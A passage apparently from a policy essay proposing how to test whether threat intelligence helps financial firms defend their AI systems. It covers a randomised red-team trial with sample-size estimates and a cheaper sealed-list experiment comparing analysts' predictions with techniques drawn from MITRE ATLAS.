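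The published CBEST findings are a free list of faults to look for. A medium-sized UK financial firm can also be tested under STAR-FS, a scheme introduced in 2024 to extend threat-led testing to more firms.

### A comparison that would settle the question

Researchers could recruit organisations with similar AI systems and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups would get the same number of tester-days, the same urgent warnings about software flaws and the same notice that outside testers would attack them at the end of the year. Equal notice matters because the stress-test study suggests that scrutiny alone can change what a bank does. Planners in one group would use current threat reports to choose what to test and which defences to improve. Planners in the other would use a fixed list of attack techniques, ranked by the damage each could do.

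At the end of the year, a red team that didn't know which group was which would attack every organisation in the same ways. Some attacks would copy methods that criminals had started using during the year. Others would be new, to test the objection that intelligence prepares defenders only for past attacks. The researchers would compare how often each group stopped or detected an attack before the red team reached its goal.

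Testing with simulated attacks takes far fewer organisations than counting real break-ins, because simulations provide many more results. If intelligence halved the frequency of compromises from 0.093 per gateway a year, researchers would need to follow about 500 gateways with intelligence and 500 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If intelligence raised the share of simulated attacks that defenders stop from 50% to 65%, about 170 attacks on each group would be enough, provided the results were independent. Attacks on the same organisation tend to succeed or fail together, so a more realistic plan is ten attacks on each of just over 30 organisations per group.

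Planners in the trial's second group would still read the news, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. Some organisations would refuse to go without intelligence for a year, although the researchers could offer it to them afterwards. Supervisors are best placed to run the trial because they already collect confidential test results. But DORA requires tests based on threat intelligence, so EU banks in the second group would need separate, voluntary tests.

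The bank could try a much cheaper experiment now. Its analysts would write down the ten techniques they most expect attackers to use against AI systems like the bank's over the next year. A colleague who hasn't seen the reports would pick ten from MITRE ATLAS. Someone would seal both lists, open them after twelve months and count how many techniques from each had appeared in credible reports of real attacks. If all 40 members of the sharing group took part, the result would depend less on one analyst's luck.

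This experiment tests prediction, not defence, and it can't count attacks that nobody notices. It also favours the analysts, because many of the reports used to score their list will come from the same sources that informed it. If the analysts still don't predict attacks better than their colleague, the bank should consider spending the money on basic defences instead.
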